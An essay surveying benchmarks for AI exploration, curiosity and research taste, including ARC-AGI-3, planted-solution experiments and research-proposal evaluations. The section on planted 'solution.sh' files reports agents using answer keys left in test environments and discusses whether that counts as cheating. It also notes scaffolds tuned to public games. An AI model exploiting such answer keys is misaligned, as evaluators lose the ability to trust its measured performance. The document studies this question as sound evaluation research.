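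The method works only because the designers created the world the data describe. Nobody can rerun a hospital's past admissions without the drug to see whether the patients' kidneys recover. The closest substitute is to test the claim on records the agent did not use to form it, such as those from later years or another hospital.

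## What do environments without instructions measure?

Designers can put an agent in a simulated world without instructions and record what it tries. In a game, the world changes with every move, and the agent can learn the rules only by playing.

### Games with hidden rules

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents the most prominent test of this kind, a set of 135 turn-based games. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Each turn, they can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. A language model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise explain only how to submit a move. The model has to find out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning.

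*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one of the games, ls20. The player moves with the arrow keys and must change the shape of a key to open the exit door. The second level adds pellets that top up a limited supply of moves, the third makes the key's colour matter, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the map. The designers make the first level of each game easy so that it works as a tutorial.

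The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a human baseline player finished a level in h actions and the agent took a,

level score = (h / a)²,

up to a cap slightly above 1. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets a quarter of the credit. To limit costs, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used about five times the human number, so a completed level is worth at least about 4%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions.

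Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels,

game score = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) / 15,

where S₁ to S₅ are the level scores. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, with twice the human's actions on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10%. The final result is the average over all games.

The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation kept the game only if at least two finished it. The 100% figure therefore means that every game is solvable, not that a typical person solves them all. The human baseline also comes only from people who completed the level.

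### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest ARC-AGI-3 score of any frontier model, 0.50%. An agent would have scored 0.7% by completing only the first level of each five-level game, using three times as many actions as a person. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

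The scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under two scaffolds, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

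ARC Prize's *Results* lists the highest scores for the November models but does not separate the two scaffolds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives the standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and the one for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Highest published score |
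|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% (launch set-up) | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the rise must come from the models, because they reached 70% to 79% without the adapter. But the scaffold still matters enough to change which model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead by about nine points on the standard scaffold, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher published maximum.

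OpenAI had noticed the effect earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise at GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The scores tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. In one game, the model then solved all six levels, though no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first. These settings contain no hints about the games, so it seems fair to credit the higher score to the model. An investigator needs to remember what it has already tried, and the standard scaffold partly tests how well a model takes notes for itself.

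A scaffold designed with the games in mind, however, can greatly raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. In March, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0.0% on another. For this reason, the Foundation excludes results on the 25 public games from its official leaderboard, and it has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%, but that result is on the public games.

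Specially built systems can also do well on games they haven't seen. The Foundation's annual contest uses private games and requires entries to be open source and run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%. ARC Prize describes Tufa Labs' entry for an earlier prize in the same contest as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python.

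Developers could also have trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The Foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of fixed puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, matched the numbers in a puzzle to the correct colours, although its prompt did not mention the colours. If this also happened with ARC-AGI-3, the November scores still show that models can master new games of this type, but they are weaker evidence of how the models would behave in an unfamiliar database.

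Models that do similarly well on the fixed puzzles can differ widely on the games. On the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3%. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, they scored 5.8% and 97.5%. Squaring the ratio of human to agent actions exaggerates this gap, since an agent that completed every level with four times the human's actions would also score about 6%. The two models also may not have used the same scaffold. Still, success on the puzzles does not guarantee efficient play on the games.

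### Can systematic search earn the score?

An agent could in principle win by trying everything, without forming any idea of what the game is about. Rudakov and colleagues tested how far this would go in the preview version of ARC-AGI-3, which had six games and 52 levels. Their program uses no language model and needs no training:

1. It divides the picture into single-colour regions and ranks them by how likely they are to be something the player can click.
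2. It treats each distinct picture as a state, and records which action leads from one state to another.
3. In each state, it tries a highly ranked action that it has not tried there before.
4. If none remains, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one. When it runs out of those too, it moves on to lower-ranked actions.

The program solved a median of 30 levels over five runs. When Rudakov and colleagues limited it to 4,000 actions per game, it solved 10 levels in the three private games. A random player solved 6, and a scaffold built around GPT-4.1 solved 5. In the official contest, a bug trapped the program in a loop of resets, so it solved only 12 private levels, but it still came third.

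Systematic search could earn a good score under the preview's rules, which counted completed levels and used the number of actions only to break ties. A full run allowed up to 96,000 actions per game. Under the current rules, the same strategy would earn very little. If a person needs 50 actions to finish a level, the Foundation would stop the program after about 250. Even without that limit, a search that took 5,000 actions would score (50/5,000)², or 0.01%. The Foundation also rejects levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. Systematic search could not reach 70% under these rules, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

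Search can still help once the agent knows the rules. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. An agent with such rules can work through thousands of possible moves in its reasoning or in code without taking any actions in the game. This is a legitimate way to play, because the agent first had to learn the rules from a few real moves. But a high score therefore reflects both learning how a world works from little evidence and planning within it, and only the learning has much to do with investigation.

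The scoring also discourages exploration beyond what is needed to win. An agent that works out the goal and reaches it immediately scores higher than one that stops to examine an odd object. That is sensible in a test of efficiency, but an open investigation of a hospital record may depend on stopping to examine oddities.

### Exploring without a theory

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, studied the moves players made. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games and compared 144 successful human runs with 119 successful runs by language models in game-playing scaffolds. A language model classified the purpose of each stretch of play from what the player said or wrote, and the researchers reviewed its categories.

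Of the human actions meant to gather information, 49.2% tested a specific hypothesis and 40.6% explored something unfamiliar without one. For example, a player who saw purple objects for the first time clicked on them to see what would happen. The models tested hypotheses about as often (49.0%), but only 10.7% of their information-gathering actions explored something without a hypothesis.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues conclude that humans explore without a hypothesis more often than models do. This conclusion is uncertain because another 35.5% of the models' actions combined several of these purposes, compared with 0.1% of the humans'. If most of those combined actions included some exploration without a hypothesis, the difference would disappear.

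### Exploration Checkpoint Coverage

Exploration without a hypothesis is easier to study when agents have no goal to achieve. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents without a task in three text-based worlds: a household, a simulated science laboratory and a game about crafting objects from raw materials. They gave the agents up to 100 steps and prompted them to explore freely and gather as much useful information as possible.

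For each world, the researchers listed checkpoints that a competent explorer should find, such as reachable locations, important objects and what the agent can do with them. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC) is the share that the agent found. With M checkpoints c₁ to c_M and a trajectory τ,

ECC(τ) = (1/M) Σ 1(cᵢ ∈ τ),

where the term inside the sum is 1 if the agent reached, observed or otherwise verified the checkpoint and 0 if it did not.

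Ye and colleagues also tested whether the exploration was useful. They gave each explorer's summary of what it had learned to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much the summary changed that model's success on actual tasks.

| Explorer | Steps (household / laboratory / crafting) | Average ECC | Change in task success, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 / 98 / 97 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
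| GPT-4.1 | 25 / 51 / 31 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19 / 88 / 22 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on tasks | 36 / 43 / 15 | 18.8% | −0.8 |

Claude explored almost everything, and its notes helped. Qwen3-4B's notes did more harm than good, which suggests that incomplete notes can be worse than none. But the amount explored doesn't fully explain how useful the notes were, since the trained version of Qwen3-4B explored less than the original and its notes did less harm. Claude may also write better notes.

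The last row is the most relevant to fixed questions. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for completing tasks. Its coverage fell by about a third, partly because it stopped sooner. In the laboratory, it took half as many steps and its coverage dropped from 29.3% to 12.9%. In the household, it took nearly twice as many steps but still found slightly less. The coverage of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 22.2% to 12.6% after the same kind of training.

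Training on tasks need not have this effect. When the researchers mixed in one exploration run for every five task runs and rewarded the exploration by its ECC, Qwen3-4B's success rate on the tasks also improved, to 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. It rose to 79.5% when the model could explore first. Both trained models are small, and Claude Opus 4.5 explores thoroughly although its developers presumably trained it on many tasks too. The experiment shows that rewarding only success can narrow a small model's behaviour, but not that it does so in frontier models.

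ECC has the opposite bias to ARC-AGI-3, because it rewards breadth and ignores efficiency. An agent that opened every drawer in the house would score well, as would a program that tried every untested action. Measuring breadth works in a world small enough to cover in 100 steps. In a large database, the share of fields an agent opens does not show whether it chose the right ones. Because ECC tells the agent to explore, it also does not test whether the agent would have explored without being told to.

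### A solution left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents look into things nobody told them to look for. They took three benchmarks of ordinary tasks and planted a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. The solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working directory in Terminal-Bench and in SWE-Bench Verified, where agents repair real software. In AppWorld, where agents run errands in simulated apps, it was a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

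The researchers recorded how often an agent came across the solution and how often it opened the file or ran the command. The table shows the range for three models, as shares of all runs.

| Benchmark | Came across the solution | Used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack *environmental curiosity*, the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. In their view, agents use the environment to fetch information they expect, not to revise their plans.

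The Terminal-Bench figures support this less strongly than the other two. The researchers write that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they find, but the 37% to 50% range is calculated from all runs, including those in which the agent never saw the file. In runs where the agent did see the file, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used it 46% of the time, and the other two models used it about 63%.

Several changes affected how often gpt-oss-120b used the solutions. On Terminal-Bench, raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased use from 11% to 37%. On SWE-Bench, adding a tool for editing files reduced use from 17.4% to 11.3%, although the model completed more tasks with the tool. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing without looking around first. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks used the AppWorld solutions less often than one trained on a broader set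 (3.7% against 6.3%), even though it was better at the tasks.

### Did the models think it was cheating?

An agent that finds a file called "solution.sh" during a test might leave it alone because opening it looks like cheating, and developers have good reason to train models not to exploit such shortcuts. A low rate of use could therefore be a sign of integrity rather than a lack of curiosity.

The study only partly rules this out. For runs where the agent never used the solution, Engländer and colleagues had a language model, GLM-4.7, read what two of the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. In 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the agent and benchmark, the agent said it preferred to solve the task by itself. Open refusals to cheat would probably fall into that category, so they were rare. But the classification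 had no separate category for refusing to cheat, and an agent can avoid the solution without explaining why. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution but did nothing about it in 44.6% of these cases, which fits either explanation.

Other results count against the cheating explanation, at least on Terminal-Bench. Renaming the file to "README.md", which suggests ordinary instructions, barely changed how often gpt-oss-120b opened it (37.5% against 37.1%). A message asking the model to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant raised the rate from 37% to 53%, even though the message didn't give it permission to use the file.

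The model's inconsistency is also informative. For a task with n attempts, c of which used the solution, the researchers estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts would use it as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and average this over the tasks. With k = 10, the figure for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench was 82.5%. It used the solution at least once in ten attempts on most tasks, so it was not following a firm rule against doing so.

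AppWorld's results are harder to interpret. The models almost never ran the command, which the documentation said would return the solution, and the researchers did not test a more neutral wording. A better experiment would vary only how legitimate the help appears. One version could describe the file as a colleague's notes on the same problem, and another as the examiner's answer key. If agents opened the notes much more often than the answer key, reluctance to cheat would explain part of the gap. If they ignored both, Engländer and colleagues would be right that the agents had missed something useful.

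Even with that settled, the planted solution would test only part of an open investigation. The agent already has a task, and the file matters because it helps with it. A hospital analyst who notices something unexpected also has to decide whether it matters, without a task to judge it against.

### Five conditions for curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas and colleagues ask what an agent would need, beyond good behaviour on tests like these, to count as curious. They draw on decades of work in reinforcement learning on building agents that explore for the sake of learning. Early designs rewarded an agent for being surprised. Such an agent could watch random noise on a television forever, because it would never learn to predict the next picture. Later designs instead rewarded improvement in the agent's predictions, so it no longer had a reason to keep watching noise.

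From this tradition, they derive five conditions and propose behavioural tests for the first four.

| Condition | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Predict the environment | Maintain a model of how the environment responds to its actions | The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and testers score the prediction |
| C2: Update from interaction | Improve that model from what it observes during the current episode | Its errors on new cases fall by more than those of an agent that did not get the observations |
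| C3: Act to learn | Choose actions for what they are likely to teach it | Between actions equally useful for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when testers remove the signal that rewards learning |
| C4: Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned after the observations have left its context window, the text it can take in at once | Its predictions stay accurate after a reset that spares its stored memory, but not after one that wipes it |
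| C5: Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what is worth understanding | None |

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious within a given task, but open-ended curiosity also requires the fifth. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents mostly lack even curiosity within a task. An agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so in their view it explores "stochastically", by chance variation in sampling, rather than curiously. They make exceptions for a few systems with an explicit loop of prediction and learning. Of these, AutoDiscovery comes closest to the fifth condition, although people still choose its datasets.

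The main reply is that ordinary agents already learn from their surroundings through in-context learning, and that it hardly matters whether the learning takes place in the weights or in the context. A language model's predictions improve as observations build up in its context, even though its weights don't change. For example, a model that has watched an object in a game move left three times will predict the fourth move better than it did the first. Some researchers describe this as an implicit form of Bayesian inference.

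Amayuelas and colleagues largely concede this for C1 and C2, but not for C3 and C4. They argue that an agent still chooses its actions based on the task, not on what it expects to learn, and that it loses anything it learned when its context fills up. They add that better prompting or sampling cannot fix either problem.

Their answer on C4 is weaker for agents whose scaffolds store what they have learned. Both of ARC Prize's scaffolds carry forward either the model's own notes or a condensed history. A model that writes down a game's rules and relies on them a hundred moves later seems to do what the test for C4 requires.

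C3 is harder to judge. About half of the models' information-gathering moves in the think-aloud study tested a hypothesis, which looks like acting to learn. But the models were also trying to win, so these moves don't show what the models would do if two actions were equally useful for the task. The second half of the proposed test also assumes that the agent has a separate signal for learning that testers can switch off. An ordinary language model has no obvious signal like this, so it could consistently prefer informative actions and still fail the test.

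The recent ARC-AGI-3 results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that agents explore only by chance variation. An agent that plays unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people must be learning from what it sees and using that to choose its moves. By the standard the claim's proponents apply to systems whose workings are hidden, the conclusion should be that nobody has yet demonstrated curiosity in these models, not that they lack it. Running the four tests on a current frontier model would be a good next step.

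### Inferring a goal and originating one

The fifth condition shows that "no instructions" is ambiguous. In one game, an agent running on Claude noted that it did not know the goal. It considered whether to align a shape with a target or fit the shape into a template, and used the game's responses to find out. Liu, Warrier and colleagues counted 83 occasions when models in successful runs were unsure of a level's goal, and on 79 of them the model had at least one candidate in mind. This is a form of investigation, but the agent was inferring a goal that the designers had already written into the game.

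To originate a goal, an agent has to decide what is worth achieving or understanding when there is no hidden answer to find. ARC Prize says its games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear". An agent does set goals as it plays, but it earns points only for reaching the goal the designers chose. Suppose an agent playing ls20 chose to study the object that changes the key's shape and worked out exactly how it behaves, but never opened the door. It would score zero, even though it might understand the game better than an agent that had won.

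One could object that people seldom invent goals from nothing either. An analyst who receives a patient's number knows what hospitals are for, and can infer that a preventable stroke matters more than what the patient chose for breakfast. Deciding what to investigate may largely consist of inferring from context what somebody would want to know. If so, skill at inferring hidden goals is relevant to open investigation, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging.

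That inference is easier in the games than in a patient's record, however. Each level has one correct goal and ends when the player reaches it, so the player learns both that the guess was right and when to stop. An analyst reading a patient's record gets neither signal. Games can therefore test whether an agent guesses the goal well and checks its guesses efficiently, but not whether it can judge the value of a finding without confirmation.

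Testers could remove the winning condition from a game, let the agent play for a fixed number of moves and see what it chose to learn about. They could check whether it had learned the rules by asking it to predict what would happen next. To test C5, though, they would also have to judge whether the agent had chosen something worth learning, and they could not judge that from the rules of the game.

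## Can a model's choice of what to study be tested directly?

Research taste is the judgement of which questions or experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their outcomes. Scientists have to use it whenever they choose a project. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to measure it in language models, mostly with machine-learning research as the subject.

### Why taste is hard to score

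Suppose a laboratory can run only one of five experiments. To judge whether it chose well, an observer would need to know what all five would have shown, but the laboratory may never run the other four. Even the value of the one it runs can take years to become clear, as other researchers build on the result or ignore it.

*TastyBench* (2025), an early attempt, measured a project's quality by the rate at which its paper gained citations. Models near the frontier at the time predicted this rate poorly, but the researchers suspected that it was a flawed measure. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that citations partly reflect how well known the laboratory and the journal are. Citations also accumulate so slowly that a newer model may have learned the outcome in training.

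Experts can give an answer sooner, but they often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Their preferences agreed only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs, counting only strongly confident preferences. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, on which estimated agreement is 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes proposals that divide experts, some of which may be good ideas that only a few people recognise.

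Another approach is to set the problem in advance and judge the model's choice of experiments by a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems, in areas such as selecting training data. The model under test only described experiments, and a separate agent wrote and ran the code, so weak programming could not hide good judgement. If a human expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the model's *compute multiplier* would be 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

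The best model therefore chooses experiments more efficiently than experts do, at least when someone else has set the problem and each experiment gives quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn also count the ability to pick interesting problems as part of research taste, but their benchmark does not measure that ability.

### Running every proposal

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, let models choose their own questions and then had agents attempt every experiment they proposed. Six models read seven papers on language processing, all first posted in August or September 2026, so few follow-up studies existed. Each model received the full paper and its code, but no suggested gap, direction or hypothesis. The instructions included "Choose your own questions and methods." For each paper, the procedure was as follows:

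1. The model searches the literature and proposes five *minimum viable experiments*, which are inexpensive tests of whether a direction deserves a larger study. For each one, it states a hypothesis, the closest earlier work and a *registered event*, such as a statistic that exceeds a set threshold.
2. The model estimates the probability of each event and ranks the five experiments by how worth pursuing they are.
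3. A separate agent, which does not see the forecasts or the ranking, attempts each experiment on one GPU in at most 45 minutes.
4. Three LLM judges, called auditors, examine the results.

Each model did this once alone and once as a team, in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts and a fourth chose the final five. One run failed before the model proposed anything, which left 415 proposals, and the agents completed 412 of them.

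An experiment counted as sound if most auditors found it valid and faithful to the plan. It counted as valuable if the auditors' median rating was at least 2 out of 3, and as new if neither of two other LLM judges found close earlier work. Of the proposals, 194 (47%) met all three criteria.

Kanke also measured how obvious the proposals were. Each of the six models listed ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposals matched an item on one of these lists. Separately, three LLM reviewers estimated how many of ten researchers would have thought of each experiment. A proposal counted as non-obvious if the paper had not mentioned it and at least two reviewers said few or none of the researchers would have thought of it. In all, 126 proposals were non-obvious and went beyond checking or explaining the paper, and 73 of these were among the 194.

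| Model | Proposals | Sound, valuable and new | On a list of obvious follow-ups | Non-obvious and beyond the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 16 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 37 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 38 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 33 | 12 |

The four larger models produced similar numbers of good experiments but very different kinds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote two thirds of the proposals in the last column. Of these less obvious proposals, 58% were sound, valuable and new, compared with 42% of the rest. But the reviewers recommended a larger study more often for the two Claude models' experiments, so an unusual experiment was not necessarily promising.

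About 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper, and 24% checked one of its claims. Only 5% opened a new direction, and even those followed up on something the paper had suggested. The models also came up with the same ideas. One paper on a faster way to generate text had an appendix arguing that its method was correct. All four larger models, both alone and as teams, wrote the same check of that argument as their first experiment.

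Kanke concludes that current agents seem to be better at checking a paper and extending it in predictable ways than at proposing new research. This fits the proposals, but it doesn't show that the models are less original than people, because no human researchers did the same task and they might also have proposed mostly extensions. The 45-minute limit also favours small ideas. The models under test wrote the lists of obvious follow-ups, which contain up to 60 experiments per paper, so the lists don't show what a researcher would find obvious.

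All the labels come from models. As a check, another model inserted a defect into a copy of each of ten completed experiments. The majority of auditors caught eight of the defects and flagged none of the originals. The judgements of novelty are less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol found close earlier work for 117 proposals and Claude Opus 5.5 for 28, so the figure of 194 depends heavily on the stricter judge.

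### Could the models pick their best experiment?

A model that proposes good experiments may still choose poorly among them. In 38% of runs, the model's top choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with the 20% expected from a random pick. But the top choice was the auditors' favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the model had written first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). This does not show that ranking helps, but with only seven papers, the study cannot rule out a useful improvement.

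One possible explanation is that models write their best idea first, so a separate ranking would add little to the order of writing. The models did rank the experiment they wrote first as their top choice in 47% of runs. But 61% of the experiments written first were on a list of obvious follow-ups, compared with 35% of those written fifth.

The auditors also favoured obvious follow-ups, and two of the three were among the models being tested. Some of the agreement between models and auditors may therefore reflect a shared preference for safe experiments. The models' first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

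The forecasts give a similar picture. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. The models scored 0.192, while a forecast based only on how often events occurred for the other papers scored 0.240. The models had some idea of what would happen. But fresh copies of the same models, which saw only the paper and the five plans, did about as well. The original models had also read the code and searched the literature, and this gave them no measurable advantage.

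A sound experiment can be worthwhile even if its registered event does not occur. The reviewers found the evidence from such experiments informative half of the time, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests than the two Claude models, and their events occurred in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for the Claude models. A benchmark that rewarded models whenever their predictions came true would encourage them to predict what everybody expects.

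The rankings also had no consequences, because all five experiments would run regardless, and the models had this information. A model might deliberate more if only its first choice would run.

### Agreement with human choices

Running every candidate experiment is practical when each takes 45 minutes, but not when a project takes a year. For larger questions, researchers have instead compared models' choices with people's.

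In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of machine learning and had them write research proposals. The researchers then compared sets of 300 proposals with the papers people published in each area between January and August 2026. A language model summarised every document under five headings, including its problem, approach and research plan, and an LLM judge decided which parts of two summaries matched.

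Rare matches count for more. If a share q of human papers match a similar human paper on some part, that part has the weight

w = −log₂ q.

Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28% shared a problem with a similar paper but only 4% shared an approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 for a shared problem and 4.6 for a shared approach, so the approach counts about two and a half times as much.

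Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way and used the result as the human level. The agents reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. The human papers had an advantage in numbers, with 1,136 to 5,188 per area, but when two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were papers, their scores rose only a little.

To test whether low agreement meant that the agents had good ideas nobody had pursued yet, 11 reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, proposals that matched no human paper averaged 38 overall, and those that matched one averaged 39. For expected success, the unmatched proposals averaged 47 and the matched ones 54. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

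The overall ratings hardly support that conclusion, and the ratings of individual models count against using agreement with human ideas as a measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest matching scores, but its overall rating of 46.9 was the highest of any model and close to the human papers' 49.5. Its proposals also scored higher than the papers on soundness and contribution. The review included only 16 proposals per model, so the exact ratings are uncertain, but a good measure of taste should not rank the model with the lowest-rated proposals first.

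One published mismatch shows how this can happen. Some language models are divided into many "experts" and use only a few at a time. Loading the inactive ones from slower memory takes time. A 2026 paper retrained the part that selects experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B identified the same problem but proposed predicting which experts the model would need and loading them early. The benchmark counts this approach as a miss, although it might work just as well. The paper's approach could also be tested and revised before publication, while the agent had only the earlier literature.

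Trehan and Chopra tested a narrower choice, using 80 pairs of possible next steps they collected for 19 machine-learning projects. In each pair, one step came from the project's own paper and the other, the distractor, came from a similar paper. For a project that had trained agents to search biomedical papers, the researchers recommended giving the agents tools for following citations. The distractor was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

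Eight models chose from each pair twice, once in each order. A model was *aligned* with the researchers on a pair if it picked their suggestion both times, which random guessing would do in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs. The models were aligned in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs. They picked the distractor both times in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs, and their answer changed with the order in the rest.

Always picking the option more similar to the project description would have scored 80%, higher than any model, without judging the merit of either option. The researchers' own suggestion was the more similar option in 64 of the 80 pairs.

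In a small pilot, ten people answered 23 of the pairs and chose the researchers' suggestion 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so the alignment scores are not directly comparable. But a model whose answer changes with the order picks the researchers' suggestion in exactly one of the two orders. Its share of single answers that match is therefore

alignment + ½ × share of unstable pairs.

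For Gemini 3 Pro, the most aligned model, this gives 67.5% + 8.75%, or about 76%. It agreed with the researchers more often than the volunteers did, though on a larger set of pairs. The volunteers may have had good reasons to disagree, so this doesn't show that the model has better taste.

Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that a distractor may be the better direction, so they report alignment instead of accuracy. Comparing models' choices with researchers' can show how their preferences differ. In one example, GPT-5.2 Pro preferred to test whether a training method worked more widely, while the method's inventors wanted to build it into existing software.

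Grading a model on its agreement with human choices has the same drawback as using an answer key taken from a published study, because both penalise every departure. Most departures are probably not improvements, but the score can't be used to identify the few that are.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

Judges can instead rate the ideas without comparing them with what people chose. Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges in *AgentIdeaBench* to find out what changes when a model selects its own reading. In one version of the test, the model received the name of a narrow research field and a set of papers, and proposed one hypothesis in 80 to 150 words. In the other, it received only the name of the field and could make up to ten calls to a literature search tool.

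Three LLM judges scored each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on five qualities, after a program had retrieved earlier work for comparison. The total is

score = (2O + 1.5I + F + 0.5C + 0.5S) / 5.5,

where O is originality, I impact, F feasibility, C clarity and S specificity. Mo and colleagues ran 33 models both ways in 40 fields, and based their main analysis on 28 of them.

Letting these models search for themselves raised their hypotheses' average score by 0.34. Feasibility rose by 1.21, while originality changed by −0.14, which was not statistically significant. Feasibility accounts for about two thirds of the gain when all five changes are entered in the formula.

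The benefit was uneven, with the strongest quarter of the models gaining 0.76 points on average and the weakest quarter losing 0.18. The eight strongest models scored within 0.39 points of one another when they were given papers, but their scores spanned 1.39 points when they did their own searches. Supplying the papers in a test can therefore hide real differences between models.

However, these differences do not seem to come from choosing better papers. When Mo and colleagues gave each model the papers from its own searches all at once, its score was on average only 0.08 higher than with the original supplied set. Most of the benefit came from searching, reading and revising. The test also fixes the field in advance, so it measures how well a model works with literature more than whether it can find a subject worth studying.

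LLM judges are a weak basis for conclusions about originality, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge. Their checks against human judgement gave the least support to the originality scores, and they have not yet had experts rate the hypotheses for novelty. LLM judges may also be too lenient. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 frontier models judge the soundness of 1,099 real research proposals, and Kanke summarises the result as a strong bias towards approval.

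Human experts can also misjudge ideas that nobody has tried. In an earlier study, experts had rated a language model's research ideas above those of human researchers. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of these ideas, 24 written by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 by human experts. The researchers received ideas at random within their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

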